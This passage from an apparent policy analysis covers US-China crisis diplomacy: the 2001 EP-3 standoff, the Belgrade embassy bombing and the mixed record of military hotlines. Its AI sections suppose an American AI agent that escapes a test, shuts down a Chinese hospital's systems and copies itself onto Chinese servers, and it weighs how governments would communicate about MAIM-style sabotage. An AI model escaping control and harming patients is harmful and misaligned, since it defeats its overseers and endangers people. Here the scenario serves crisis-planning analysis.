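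In his first public statement, on the afternoon of 3 April, Jiang said that the United States bore full responsibility, must apologise and must stop its surveillance flights along the Chinese coast. Tang writes that Jiang deliberately raised the subject during a meeting with a foreign visitor. On the same day, in Canberra, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission reportedly assured Australia's foreign minister that China would grant access to the crew and settle the matter through diplomacy. The Chinese press left those assurances out of its coverage of the vice-chairman's trip. Anyone who followed only the public demands would have thought Beijing less willing to settle than it was.

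On 4 April, Jiang left on a long-planned tour of Latin America. According to Tang, Jiang put Hu Jintao, then vice-president, in charge of the crisis and made Tang personally responsible for the diplomacy. Tang then met Prueher for the first time since the collision. Jim Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese took three days to respond. That matches the wait to see Tang, the foreign minister, though the first meeting with Zhou came sooner.

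Moriarty also describes a meeting, probably this one, at which Prueher used his hands to show why the Chinese account was impossible. If the two aircraft had been flying side by side, 300 metres apart and at about the same speed, the fighter would have moved well ahead by the time the EP-3 crossed the gap. Tang looked at the ceiling. He told Prueher that it was an error to treat the collision as a technical matter rather than a political and diplomatic one.

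Prueher now thinks they wasted two days on the question of fault. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had served in the Clinton White House, happened to be in Beijing and advised him that the Chinese would never admit to causing the collision. Prueher persuaded Colin Powell, the secretary of state, to set the issue aside without accepting blame. That left the apology and the unauthorised landing to negotiate.

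### Six drafts of a letter

Between 5 and 10 April, Zhou and Prueher held eleven rounds of talks about a letter. Beijing wanted the United States to apologise for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the landing. It also wanted the United States to admit that the plane had entered Chinese territory without permission, and to thank China for treating the crew well. Tang's memoir gives the fullest account of the drafts.

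| Draft | Delivered, Beijing time | American offer, according to Tang | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 April, evening | "Concern" about the missing pilot | Rejected |
| 2 | 6 April, morning | Regret to his family and comrades, but no apology | Returned |
| 3 | 6 April, evening | Better wording, described as final and approved by Bush | Returned with changes |
| 4 | 7 April, noon | An apology to the Chinese people, but China must let the plane leave by 7 May | Returned |
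| 5 | 8 April, evening | "Very sorry", entry "without permission" and thanks, with no deadline for the plane | Basically satisfactory |
| 6 | 8 April, later that evening | Small changes of wording | Accepted |

Tang wrote for a party journal and presents each draft as an American retreat, so his descriptions call for some caution, but his dates are useful. Johnson remembered that the process virtually stopped when Jiang went abroad and resumed when he came home around 9 April. But the Congressional Research Service reported that Jiang was not due back until 17 April, and by Tang's dates all six drafts changed hands while Jiang was away. In this case, at least, China's top leader could set the terms and leave others to bargain.

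Messages outside the talks helped. Powell wrote to Vice Premier Qian Qichen on 4 April, which the Congressional Research Service called an apparent turning point. Two days later, in Chile, Jiang remarked that people who collide in the street normally say excuse me. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's analysis of China, says his office told Bush the remark meant that China would accept something short of a formal apology. According to a Hoover Institution chronology, Powell first said "sorry" in public on 8 April, while Vice-President Dick Cheney and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice still ruled out an apology. When Prueher suspected that the Foreign Ministry was not reporting his views accurately, he also sent messages through two men close to Jiang, both of whom he had cultivated before the crisis.

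Ambassador Prueher delivered the letter at 5:30 pm on 11 April. In it, he wrote that "the full picture of what transpired is still unclear" (Prueher 2001, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*). He conveyed "sincere regret" from Bush and Powell over the missing pilot and aircraft, and told the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also said "very sorry" for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace without verbal clearance.

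The two governments then described the letter differently. Beijing had publicly demanded *daoqian*, an apology. The Chinese version of the letter used *qianyi*, which can mean either apology or regret, and Tang says that his ministry's language experts considered "sorry" an apology when one government said it to another. American officials insisted that they had expressed sorrow without accepting blame. The two sides also disagreed about whose letter it was. Tang writes that Bush had authorised Prueher to apologise in the name of the US government, whereas Prueher remembers Powell suggesting that they attribute the wording to "that stupid ambassador".

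Bush heard of the planned release between five and six in the morning in Washington, according to PBS's *China Spy Plane Standoff Chronology*, so the news reached him within about half an hour of the handover. The crew flew out of Hainan on the morning of 12 April, after eleven days in detention. Beijing said it was releasing them for humanitarian reasons.

### The return of the aircraft

The plane's return took almost three more months. Talks on 18 and 19 April ended without a deal, and on 7 May the United States resumed its surveillance flights near China. Tang says that after this, China could not be expected to let the Americans repair the EP-3 and fly it home. Prueher recalls that the Chinese had privately agreed to let it fly out at the end of May, and that the agreement lasted until the Pentagon took over the talks and sent an envoy who tried to dictate terms. The accounts are compatible,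 since both American actions could have hardened China's position.

Under an agreement announced on 29 May, American technicians took the EP-3 apart and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried away the pieces, the last of them on 3 July. Tang saw the dismantling as symbolically important, because flying the plane home intact would have been like pretending nothing had happened. China then sent a bill for about $1 million. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China refused.

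By the end, Beijing had received an ambiguous apology and had inspected the aircraft. It had not obtained an American admission of fault, compensation it would accept or an end to the flights. Prueher recalls another ambassador's advice that diplomacy with China is a matter of "building ladders for them to climb down". In 2001 Beijing dropped most of its demands once it had something it could call an apology.

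### The embassy bombing in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton publicly apologised within three days, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call until 14 May. Meanwhile, crowds threw stones at the US embassy in Beijing for several days and set fire to the US consul general's residence in Chengdu. China demanded a formal apology, a full investigation and punishment for those responsible.

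In June, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering went to Beijing with the official explanation that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had used outdated maps and located it in the wrong place. Chinese officials said the explanation was not convincing. The two governments settled without agreeing on why the bombs had hit the embassy. By the end of the year, the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead and $28 million for the embassy building, and China had agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic property.

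Beijing was no more willing to accept the American explanation of the Belgrade bombing by 2001. He Yafei, the second-ranking diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, brought up Belgrade as another supposed "accident" when Johnson raised the EP-3 with him. Johnson replied that the United States had been at fault in 1999, had admitted it and had paid compensation, but had done nothing wrong this time. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts the bombing among nine major US-China crises since 1949 and says that it contributed to lasting animosity and suspicion.

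Moriarty thought the Chinese followed "the same script" both times, waiting until their leaders had decided what to do. His Chinese contacts believed they had managed the second crisis much better, and in one respect they had. After Belgrade, censors had left up online calls to attack American diplomatic buildings. This time Wilder's office saw them delete such calls immediately, and took this as evidence that Beijing wanted to contain the dispute.

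The comparison suggests that a prompt apology does little to get leaders talking sooner. Clinton apologised almost at once and waited about a week to speak to Jiang. Bush refused to apologise, yet his ambassador met an assistant minister in about half a day. However, in 1999 American bombs had undeniably killed Chinese civilians in an embassy, which made it much harder for Jiang to be seen talking to the American president. Calls between leaders were also unusual then. Tang describes his first phone call with Powell, on 28 June 2001, as an important event in itself.

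### The moral high ground

In both crises, the Chinese government was silent at first while officials established the facts and decided how to handle the politics. It then publicly blamed the United States and demanded a symbolic concession, and finally accepted a settlement that each side could explain in its own way. These steps overlapped. In 2001, the Foreign Ministry was already making accusations while no senior leader would speak to Washington.

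Chinese writing on crises helps explain the early accusations. Johnston reports that two specialists at China's National Defense University see winning support at home and abroad as the main reason to invoke international law in a crisis. They argue that a state that flagrantly breaks the law becomes isolated and loses diplomatic and military options. A PLA study adds that obeying the law helps China gain the moral high ground. So when Beijing blames the other side before negotiating, it is trying to establish itself as the injured party, whose demands are just. This also lets it show generosity later. In 2001, China could present the crew's release as an act of humanity by a country that had already received its apology.

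Tang ends his memoir by praising the Foreign Ministry for a "rational, beneficial, measured struggle". This is very probably the axiom "just, advantageous, restrained", used here to defend a concession, as Johnston suggested it might be. Tang could have added the principle afterwards to make a messy negotiation look planned.

Some of this behaviour is not particular to China. The Congressional Research Service mentions observers who thought Beijing had simply exploited its position as any country might. Washington also had a position on blame to defend, and within a day of the collision its Pacific commander asked reporters to consider which aircraft was more likely to have caused it. The pattern also rests on only two cases, both under the same Chinese leader.

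### Was the delay confusion or bargaining?

Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, attributes the silence mainly to confusion. At a seminar in Beijing several years later, he learned that the leadership had received five reports from Hainan that all disagreed, including one each from the navy, the army commander, the senior party official and the governor. Chinese participants told him that officials had not returned calls because they had not worked out what to do. Ted Gong, an American consular officer on Hainan, remembers his Chinese counterparts saying that they had no telephone line to Beijing.

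A harsher version of this explanation is that the PLA deliberately misled the civilian leaders. This is plausible, since local officers had good reason to hide a dead pilot's mistake. Moriarty recalls that the officials in suits looked shocked when Prueher demonstrated the geometry, and he was convinced that they had just realised the PLA had deceived them. But he was judging from their faces, and he gave this account 25 years later. The Congressional Research Service found little sign that the PLA was running the response. The defence ministry made no statement until 4 April, after Jiang and the Foreign Ministry had set out China's position, and even then it did not demand an apology. This does not rule out a false report at the start.

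The other explanation is that Beijing was bargaining. It already knew that its pilots were flying dangerously, because Washington had formally protested in December 2000, so accusing the Americans protected it from a charge it could expect. It also had 24 people whom Washington badly wanted back, and it let diplomats see them one visit at a time during the talks. Tang's account supports this interpretation more than he may have intended. He doesn't mention conflicting reports, but writes that the central leadership had given directions on strategy and tactics by the first day, and that he met Prueher on 4 April to increase the pressure on the Americans.

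Wilder offers a third explanation, that Jiang had to let the Chinese public mourn a dead pilot before he could be seen to settle with the Americans. CIA analysts guessed from past cases that this would take about a week, and White House staff kept calling to ask whether they were sure.

Confusion probably accounts for most of the first half-day, when Prueher could not get through to anyone. It explains little of the following ten days, when Chinese negotiators knew exactly which words they wanted. But if the first reports from Hainan were false, the early confusion also made it harder for China to change its account later, because Jiang publicly committed himself to those reports on 3 April and any correction would have contradicted him. In the South China Morning Post's *Unanswered phones, missed signals*, former State Department official Susan Thornton describes a system that tries to speak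 with a single authoritative voice and does not correct what it has said. After a major accident, she says, it needs days or weeks to investigate, weigh the politics and reach a consensus.

### If an American AI system harmed people in China

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers, and patients die. Washington learns what happened within hours and calls Beijing to explain. Judging by 1999 and 2001, Washington should expect no useful answer for perhaps half a day, then a list of accusations from a ministry official, and no conversation between leaders for a week or more. American officials could easily mistake the silence for preparation to retaliate, although it was not a sign of that in 2001.

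The explanation would probably fail at first. Chinese officials did not believe that the CIA had relied on an old map, and they may find it even harder to believe that software attacked a hospital without instructions. Technical evidence might not help much. Prueher knew more about flying than any of the Chinese negotiators, and he still had to drop the subject before he could make progress. The evidence would still be worth sending, because some of the officials receiving it might have heard only a local version of events. Washington would also do well to tell Beijing before the press, and to begin with the Chinese victims.

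The risk is greater if American policy already includes threats of sabotage. Under MAIM, China would expect covert attacks on its computer systems and would have a strong reason to regard an accident as the first of them. An American denial would do little to persuade China, because a saboteur would also deny responsibility.

An AI accident could also continue while the governments argue. The EP-3 landed 26 minutes after the collision, and the damage did not get worse during the eleven days of talks, but a runaway agent might spread to new systems every hour. China also turned down American help in the search for Wang Wei, so it might well refuse a software fix from the company whose product had caused the harm. Urgent technical requests, such as asking the hospital to disconnect certain servers, should therefore be kept separate from the discussion of blame, and Chinese engineers should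 be able to act on them without conceding anything. Even that might not be enough, since in 2001 the PLA kept Sealock waiting after the Foreign Ministry had agreed that he could see the crew.

Beijing would have its own reasons to prolong the matter. It would probably hold copies of the agent, as it held the EP-3, and would want to study them before returning anything. It would also want an apology.

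Most of the circumstances that kept the 2001 crisis fairly calm are gone. Prueher thinks China's reaction was milder because it wanted to host the Olympics and join the World Trade Organization, and because he and Jiang trusted each other. Amanda Hsiao told the South China Morning Post that a similar collision now would take much longer than eleven days to resolve. Diplomats would spend some of that time finding words that one side could call an apology and the other sympathy. They could draft this wording before an accident, so that it expresses sorrow for any harm and leaves the cause to a later investigation.

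## Military hotlines and why they go unanswered

When the EP-3 landed on Hainan in 2001, the American and Chinese presidents had shared a secure telephone line for three years, but the American ambassador still waited about twelve hours for a meeting. Washington has since negotiated more lines and agreements. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews their record and concludes that Beijing rarely uses them in a real crisis. That is largely right for sudden incidents, but calls have gone better when officials arranged them days ahead or when they brought Beijing news it wanted. This difference matters for any plan that relies on an emergency call about AI.

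### The lines and who uses them

The first agreements followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. In January 1998 the US defence secretary signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing, and in April the two foreign ministers announced the presidential line. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in George W. Bush's White House, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that a maritime agreement of the late 1990s, evidently this one, was meant to let the American commander in the Pacific reach his Chinese counterpart quickly, but he says it didn't work. But according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, the agreement only arranged meetings about safety at sea and in the air, and contained nothing on communication during a crisis.

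The Pentagon also formally proposed a hotline to the PLA, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2004, but more than three years passed before a Chinese general said the PLA would discuss it. Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that Bush raised the matter directly with President Hu Jintao in September 2007 and that officials completed the agreement in Shanghai the following February. Some observers doubted that a lack of equipment was the problem. *A Military Hotline Would Mean Little*, a 2007 commentary in the International Herald Tribune, noted that China had destroyed one of its own satellites that January and refused to confirm it for two weeks, although other governments could already ask through their embassies or the United Nations.

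The two countries have added further arrangements since, and China has separate ones with Japan and the Philippines.

| Line or agreement | Date | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | January 1998 | US and Chinese officers, at meetings on safety |
| Presidential link | April 1998 | The two presidents |
| Defense Telephone Link | February 2008, with video from 2015 | Defence ministers and senior commanders |
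| Memoranda on major military activities and on safe encounters | 2014 | The two militaries |
| Space hotline | 2015 | Officials dealing with problems in orbit |
| Cybercrime hotline | 2016 | Officials dealing with cybercrime |
| Crisis Communications Working Group | 2020 | US and Chinese defence officials, at meetings |
| Japan–China maritime and aerial mechanism | 2018, with a hotline from March 2023 | The two defence ministries |
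| Philippines–China coast guard hotline | About 2017, defunct by August 2023 | The two coast guards |
| Philippines–China maritime communication mechanism | In use by August 2023 | The two foreign ministries |

Several of these arrangements provide only for meetings or rules, so they cannot carry a message in an emergency. Contact between theatre commanders, who control the ships and aircraft most likely to collide, has developed slowly. A dialogue between them was still only a proposal in August 2022. In late 2025 the Pentagon was pressing for more discussions at that level, according to TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness to respond*.

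### Placing a call on the Defense Telephone Link

The Defense Telephone Link is an encrypted video connection that the two sides have to book. The most detailed public description comes from General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff and was therefore the most senior American officer. Milley, in *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, a memorandum for Congress, explains how he arranged to speak to General Li Zuocheng, then head of the PLA's Joint Staff Department:

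1. Milley's staff agreed on the aims of the call with the defence secretary's China office, and shared talking points with the State Department and others.
2. They sent a request to the defence attaché's office at the US embassy in Beijing.
3. The attaché's office passed the request to the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation and waited for an answer.
4. If the PLA agreed, the two generals spoke on screen while their staffs listened off camera.
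5. Milley's staff then sent a summary to other departments.

Milley wrote that arranging a call took days if not weeks, and that he had no other way to communicate with the PLA. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*, an Associated Press report from February 2023, the 2008 agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, though top officials can talk immediately.

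David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the final agreement, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but nothing happened.

Some of the delay comes from the American side. On October 22, 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper told Milley to contact Li. The Joint Staff took the request to the Beijing embassy four days later, on the 26th, and the generals spoke on the 30th.

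### What happened when someone called

In March 2009, Chinese ships surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told the Associated Press that the Americans called and nobody answered. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters that he had not used the hotline. Both statements could be true, since Gates was speaking for himself and another office may have made the call. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, recalls from his time on the White House staff that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the incident. If so, communication succeeded after a delay, although the incident is usually cited as a failure.

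There was no such recovery in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin both failed to reach their counterparts.

The clearest refusal came the next February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the continental United States. Washington said the balloon was spying, and Beijing said it was collecting weather data. According to Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, American diplomats had asked about the balloon in the preceding days and got silence, then a trickle of information, evidently because Beijing did not think it was a big issue. Within hours of the shootdown, Austin asked to speak to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, the Chinese defence ministry explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

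The Philippines had a similar experience on 5 August 2023, when a Chinese coast guard ship fired water cannon at boats supplying a Philippine outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. The Philippine foreign ministry tried its line to Beijing during the incident but could not get through for several hours, according to Rappler's *China didn’t pick up phone during water cannon incident*. Inquirer's *NSC spox* quotes a Philippine security official as saying that China answered after the encounter ended. In CNN Philippines' *Hotline between PH, China coast guards now defunct* (2023), a Philippine official says that his side had tried the separate coast guard line in every maritime incident with China over six years without ever getting a conversation. BusinessWorld reported that the Philippine coast guard had stopped using that line and would rely on the foreign ministry's.

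On 6 December 2025 a fighter from the Chinese carrier Liaoning intermittently pointed its radar at Japanese F-15s, which can be a step towards firing a missile. Sources told Jiji Press that the defence hotline did not appear to be working (*Japan-China Hotline Seen Not Functioning after Radar Incident*, 2025). Tokyo discloses little about the line's use, so outsiders cannot tell when Japan called or what happened.

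China's navy got a routine notice through to Japan's that day, although the ministries' line apparently failed. A Chinese media outlet released what it said was a recording of the notice, which announced that flight training was about to start. In Jiji Press' *Koizumi Raps China's Info Prior to Radar Incident as Insufficient* (2025), Japan's defence minister accepts that China gave notice but says the notice lacked the information needed to avoid danger. In the Ministry of Defense's *Remarks by Defense Minister against China's Claims on the Radar Incident* (2025), he also rejects China's claim that the Japanese pilots had interfered with the training.

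Relations did not recover in the following months. 聯合新聞網's *日中對話機制幾近停擺 日媒示警*, a Taiwanese summary of a July 2026 Kyodo report, describes dialogue between the Japanese and Chinese governments as almost at a standstill. Japan protests to China after each radar incident, but Kyodo considered this far short of formal dialogue.

These are the main reported attempts, including calls that succeeded:

| Date | Caller and intended recipient | Trigger | Result | Delay | Source |
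|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton to Jiang | Pakistan's nuclear tests | Answered | Not reported | Chen |
| May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang | Belgrade embassy bombing | Refused at first | Several days | Freeman and McFarland |
| April 2001 | US ambassador to Foreign Ministry | EP-3 collision | Unanswered at first | About 12 hours | Freeman and McFarland |
| May 2008 | US Pacific commander to PLA deputy chief | Earthquake relief flights | Answered | Not reported | Congressional Research Service |
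| March 2009 | US officials to PLA | Impeccable incident | Unanswered at first | About 24 hours | Fortune |
| 2016 | US ship to Chinese ship, by radio | Chinese seizure of an underwater drone | Acknowledged, then ignored | No reply | Freeman and McFarland |
| October 2020 | Milley to Li | Chinese fear of an American attack | Answered | 4 days | Milley |
| November 2020 | Milley to Li | Follow-up call | No call recorded | None recorded | Milley |
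| January 2021 | PLA request for Milley | Renewed contact | Answered | 8 days | Milley |
| By May 2021 | Austin to a CMC vice-chairman, three times | First high-level talks | Unsuccessful | No talks | Haenle |
| August 2022 | Austin and Milley to counterparts | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Not reached | No call | Freeman and McFarland |
| February 2023 | Austin to Wei | Balloon shootdown | Refused | No call | Fortune |
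| August 2023 | Philippine foreign ministry to Chinese counterpart | Water cannon incident | Answered after it ended | Several hours | Inquirer |
| December 2025 | Japan's defence ministry to China's | Radar incident | Line reportedly not working | Not disclosed | Jiji Press |

None of the attempts to call after a sudden confrontation led to a prompt conversation between senior officials. The calls that went through were about Pakistan, an earthquake and a feared attack that had not happened.

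### How military talks stopped and restarted

Beijing also suspends the regular meetings at which officers are supposed to get to know one another. It did so after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and January 2010. According to a 1999 Center for Naval Analyses study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Americans try to build trust through contact between officers, whereas China wants political agreement before military contact. If the political relationship breaks down, the PLA therefore has little reason to keep meeting.

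After Pelosi's visit in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of talks. Hsiao and colleagues list them as the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, the planned dialogue between theatre commanders, and the annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks, where the two sides negotiate their programme of contacts. President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that November to resume a range of dialogues, and Austin met Wei in Cambodia, less than three months before the balloon arrived.

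Biden and Xi agreed again to restore defence talks at a summit in November 2023. Austin and China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke on 16 April 2024 (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). TRT World's *China calls for greater trust with US in talks between defence chiefs* describes the call as the first substantive conversation between the two countries' defence chiefs in nearly 18 months. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin. Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024) called this the first breakdown in a year.

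Contact resumed under the second Trump administration. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong first spoke by video in September 2025, and according to Reporter.gr's *Χέγκσεθ*, Hegseth said that the United States was not seeking conflict. They met in Kuala Lumpur at the end of October, and TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reports that Hegseth announced an agreement to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual because American defense secretaries have been making them for decades.

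Meetings did become more frequent, according to comments by Hegseth in Mail.ru's *Пентагон* (2026). The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed better communication channels before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The crisis communication working group then held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. If the numbering starts with the meeting in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years. When reporters asked whether Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific would soon visit China, a Chinese defence spokesman did not confirm the visits but said that the two sides were coordinating talks at several levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

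Military contact is therefore better than it was in 2022 or 2023. But it also looked better in November 2022, shortly before Wei refused Austin's call.

### Four explanations for the silence

A simple explanation is that the person who picks up has no permission to talk. Freeman and McFarland say that a lower-level Chinese official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence. Victor Cha of CSIS told the Christian Science Monitor that officers also fear being blamed for a mistake. In Defence Blog's *Japan frustrated as China ignores crisis hotline calls*, one Japanese official says of Japan's own line that swift communication is "unrealistic" with the Chinese method, and another suspects that working-level officers need approval from above before they can answer.

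This accounts well for the first hours of a crisis and for the staff who told Sedney they would check. It does not explain the refusal to talk during the balloon incident, when the Chinese leadership had days to authorise a conversation and chose to justify its refusal instead. A more senior contact might not help either. In 2021 Austin tried three times to reach Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the CMC with power over the PLA. Chinese media accused Austin of ignoring protocol by not asking for the defence minister, who mainly handles foreign contacts and has no operational command of forces.

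Another explanation is that a reliable hotline might encourage the US Navy to operate closer to China's coast, since it could call if something went wrong, much as seat belts might encourage drivers to speed. Green says that China does not want to make American patrols over the South China Sea easier. In 2021 a Chinese defence spokesman complained that Washington was asking for a hotline while increasing its forces in the region. Some Chinese scholars have told Haenle that they see talks about safe operations as an endorsement of the operations themselves.

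The complaint is probably sincere, and it fits the balloon case, where Washington used force and then wanted to explain. However, Beijing has repeatedly signed agreements of the kind it supposedly dislikes, including the 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air. American risk-taking also can't explain why Manila got no answer, or why a Soviet leader failed to get through in 1969. Covering those cases requires a much broader explanation, that Beijing ignores any caller whose conduct it blames for the problem.

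Silence may also be a form of pressure, since Chinese specialists treat crisis management partly as bargaining. Chen cites the PLA's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, which suggests using an unavoidable crisis for political ends. Chen adds that taking a call might look like giving in too early. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2023 that China opens and closes channels to show pleasure or displeasure. This fits the suspended meetings, which Beijing stopped after acts it wanted to punish. It is harder to prove for emergency calls, because the caller can't tell whether silence is deliberate or the result of confusion. Cha, who is otherwise very critical of Beijing, doubts that its lack of transparency is a tactic.

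The remaining explanation is that American callers want reassurance and Beijing prefers to withhold it. An American commander who knows that a Chinese pilot won't fire can keep flying the same route, but may stay further away if unsure. Green says, "They want us to be anxious and nervous." Haenle reports that some in China think military contact works against the PLA's aims because it reduces uncertainty. Freeman and McFarland quote Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University as saying that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

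This explanation implies that Beijing should be more willing to talk when it needs reassurance itself. That is roughly what happened in 2020, when Chinese officials feared an American attack. The explanation also helps explain why Manila's call went unanswered. An article from the U.S. Institute of Peace (2023) suggests that China may not have regarded the incident as an emergency, since its own coast guard had fired the water cannon. The Philippines wanted the encounter to stop, and Beijing had nothing to gain from the call.

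Most delays of up to a day probably happen because the officials who receive the call lack the authority to answer, and most longer ones because the leadership chooses not to. The reason for that choice that best fits the evidence is a wish to withhold reassurance, because it explains why some calls were answered and others refused, but there are too few cases to rule out other reasons. The United States also used the 2020 call to promise restraint, so a leader worried about reckless American behaviour would have had good reason to take it.

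### Calls that got through

The 2020 call is the best-known success. From August, Chinese scholars and officers warned that the Trump administration might start a conflict to help it win the November election. By mid-October the PLA was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea. Milley later testified that intelligence about these fears had prompted his calls, Good Morning America reported. Unofficial contacts had also passed the Chinese concerns to the Pentagon.

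Milley's conversation with Li on 30 October came after several other messages. A Pentagon official responsible for China had spoken to his PLA counterpart on the 20th, and the crisis working group had met on the 28th and 29th. On the 29th a PLA spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China there was no plan to start a crisis. The link worked, but Milley's call was not solely responsible for calming Beijing.

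Milley's timeline shows that the PLA asked for his second call with Li on 31 December 2020, offering 8 or 15 January, and that the two sides confirmed the 8th on 4 January, two days before the attack on the US Capitol. Commentators often misunderstand this call. Chen, for example, describes Milley as contacting Li after the attack, and takes Li's willingness to talk as evidence that Beijing will answer in a true emergency. The call was useful, since the two men talked for over an hour when Beijing was unsure about American politics. But because it was arranged in advance, it is weak evidence of how the PLA would respond to an urgent request.

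Chen recommends reserving hotlines for real emergencies, so that Beijing learns to take them seriously. Milley's experience suggests otherwise. He and Li had agreed in 2019 to talk every quarter, so in October 2020 the Pentagon was using a procedure that both staffs already knew. The Obama administration had also come to favour routine use of the link. Regular calls seem more likely than rare ones to reach an officer who is allowed to answer.

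Unanswered calls are also more newsworthy than answered ones. Haenle notes that incidents the two militaries settle quietly stay out of the headlines. Milley's timeline lists seven calls between defence ministers or between the two generals from November 2019 to January 2021, including one two weeks after Washington ordered China's consulate in Houston to close. It lists one request, for 18 November 2020, that led to no call. Milley was defending his conduct and may not have recorded every failure, but seven out of eight is far better than the press coverage would suggest.

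This bias probably hides few cases of China answering promptly in a crisis. American officials have argued for these lines for decades, and if a Chinese minister had picked up within an hour of a collision, an American official would very likely have said so by now. All seven calls in the timeline were ordinary or arranged, and none followed a sudden clash between American and Chinese forces.

Contact outside the military has a mixed record too. In 1998 Clinton used the presidential line to ask Jiang for help in dissuading Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Leaders' intervention also helped to end the EP-3 crisis, but Green recalls that Bush tried twelve times to reach Jiang in 2001 without success. Retired officers can sometimes carry messages, and Admiral Timothy Keating, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said in 2007 that he used a network of former commanders who had met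 PLA leaders. Disputes can disrupt even these contacts, and in 2010 a meeting of retired American and Chinese officers did not go ahead because of an argument over arms sales. The most durable example is the regular, low-profile talks that the two governments held from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971, although they did not recognise each other.

### Which calls about AI might get an answer

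The record gives some reason to hope that Beijing will take a call that gives it information it needs. In May 2008 the American commander in the Pacific used the Defense Telephone Link to discuss two transport aircraft carrying earthquake relief to Sichuan, and the PLA talked to him. A warning that an American AI agent had copied itself onto Chinese servers, with instructions for finding it, would resemble that call if it came before anyone was arguing about blame. A promise that Washington was not about to attack a Chinese data centre would resemble Milley's first call, provided Beijing already feared such an attack and the two sides had a few days to arrange the conversation.

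A call to enforce MAIM would be much harder to complete. If Washington called to demand that a Chinese laboratory stop a training run by midnight, the duty officer could not agree to anything, and Xi might prefer to keep Washington guessing. If the Americans then sabotaged the laboratory and called to say they would go no further, they would be in the same position as Austin after the US shot down the balloon, asking to talk after using force. On this evidence, the dialogue that Hendrycks and Khoja count on has to happen before the sabotage.

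Beijing could also apply the seat-belt argument to AI and conclude that an emergency line lets American companies run dangerous experiments and call China when one goes wrong. That objection would be weaker if the AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 also carried notices before risky tests, as the 2014 memorandum provides for major military activities.

A text-based hotline would help with the problem of authority. Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, for one that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could then acknowledge a list of affected servers at once, whereas the Defense Telephone Link allows 48 hours for a reply. The first American-Soviet hotline also used text, partly to give leaders time to read and think.

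## How Beijing signals, from warnings to missile tests

When Beijing doesn't answer a crisis call, American officials have to judge its intentions from its public statements and military movements. Since the 1950s, Beijing has usually begun with protests. If those failed, it used harsher language and had more senior officials speak, then moved troops, held exercises or fired missiles.

### Phrases, speakers and newspapers

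Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, examined Chinese threats between 1961 and 2004 for the US National Defense University. They concluded that the weight of a warning depends partly on its wording but more on who issues it. They rank leaders, official protests and commentary in People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, from highest to lowest:

| Leaders | Official protests | People's Daily |
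|---|---|---|
| Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice-premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Foreign Ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article |
| Provincial party chief or governor | Remark at a Foreign Ministry briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

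The wording also follows a rough order. At the mildest level, Beijing tells the other side that it must bear responsibility for the consequences, which need not imply anything military. After that come phrases that hint at force. A shortened version of Godwin and Miller's list, from mild to severe, runs as follows:

1. The other side is "playing with fire".
2. China has shown great restraint, which nobody should mistake for weakness.
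3. China "cannot stand idly by".
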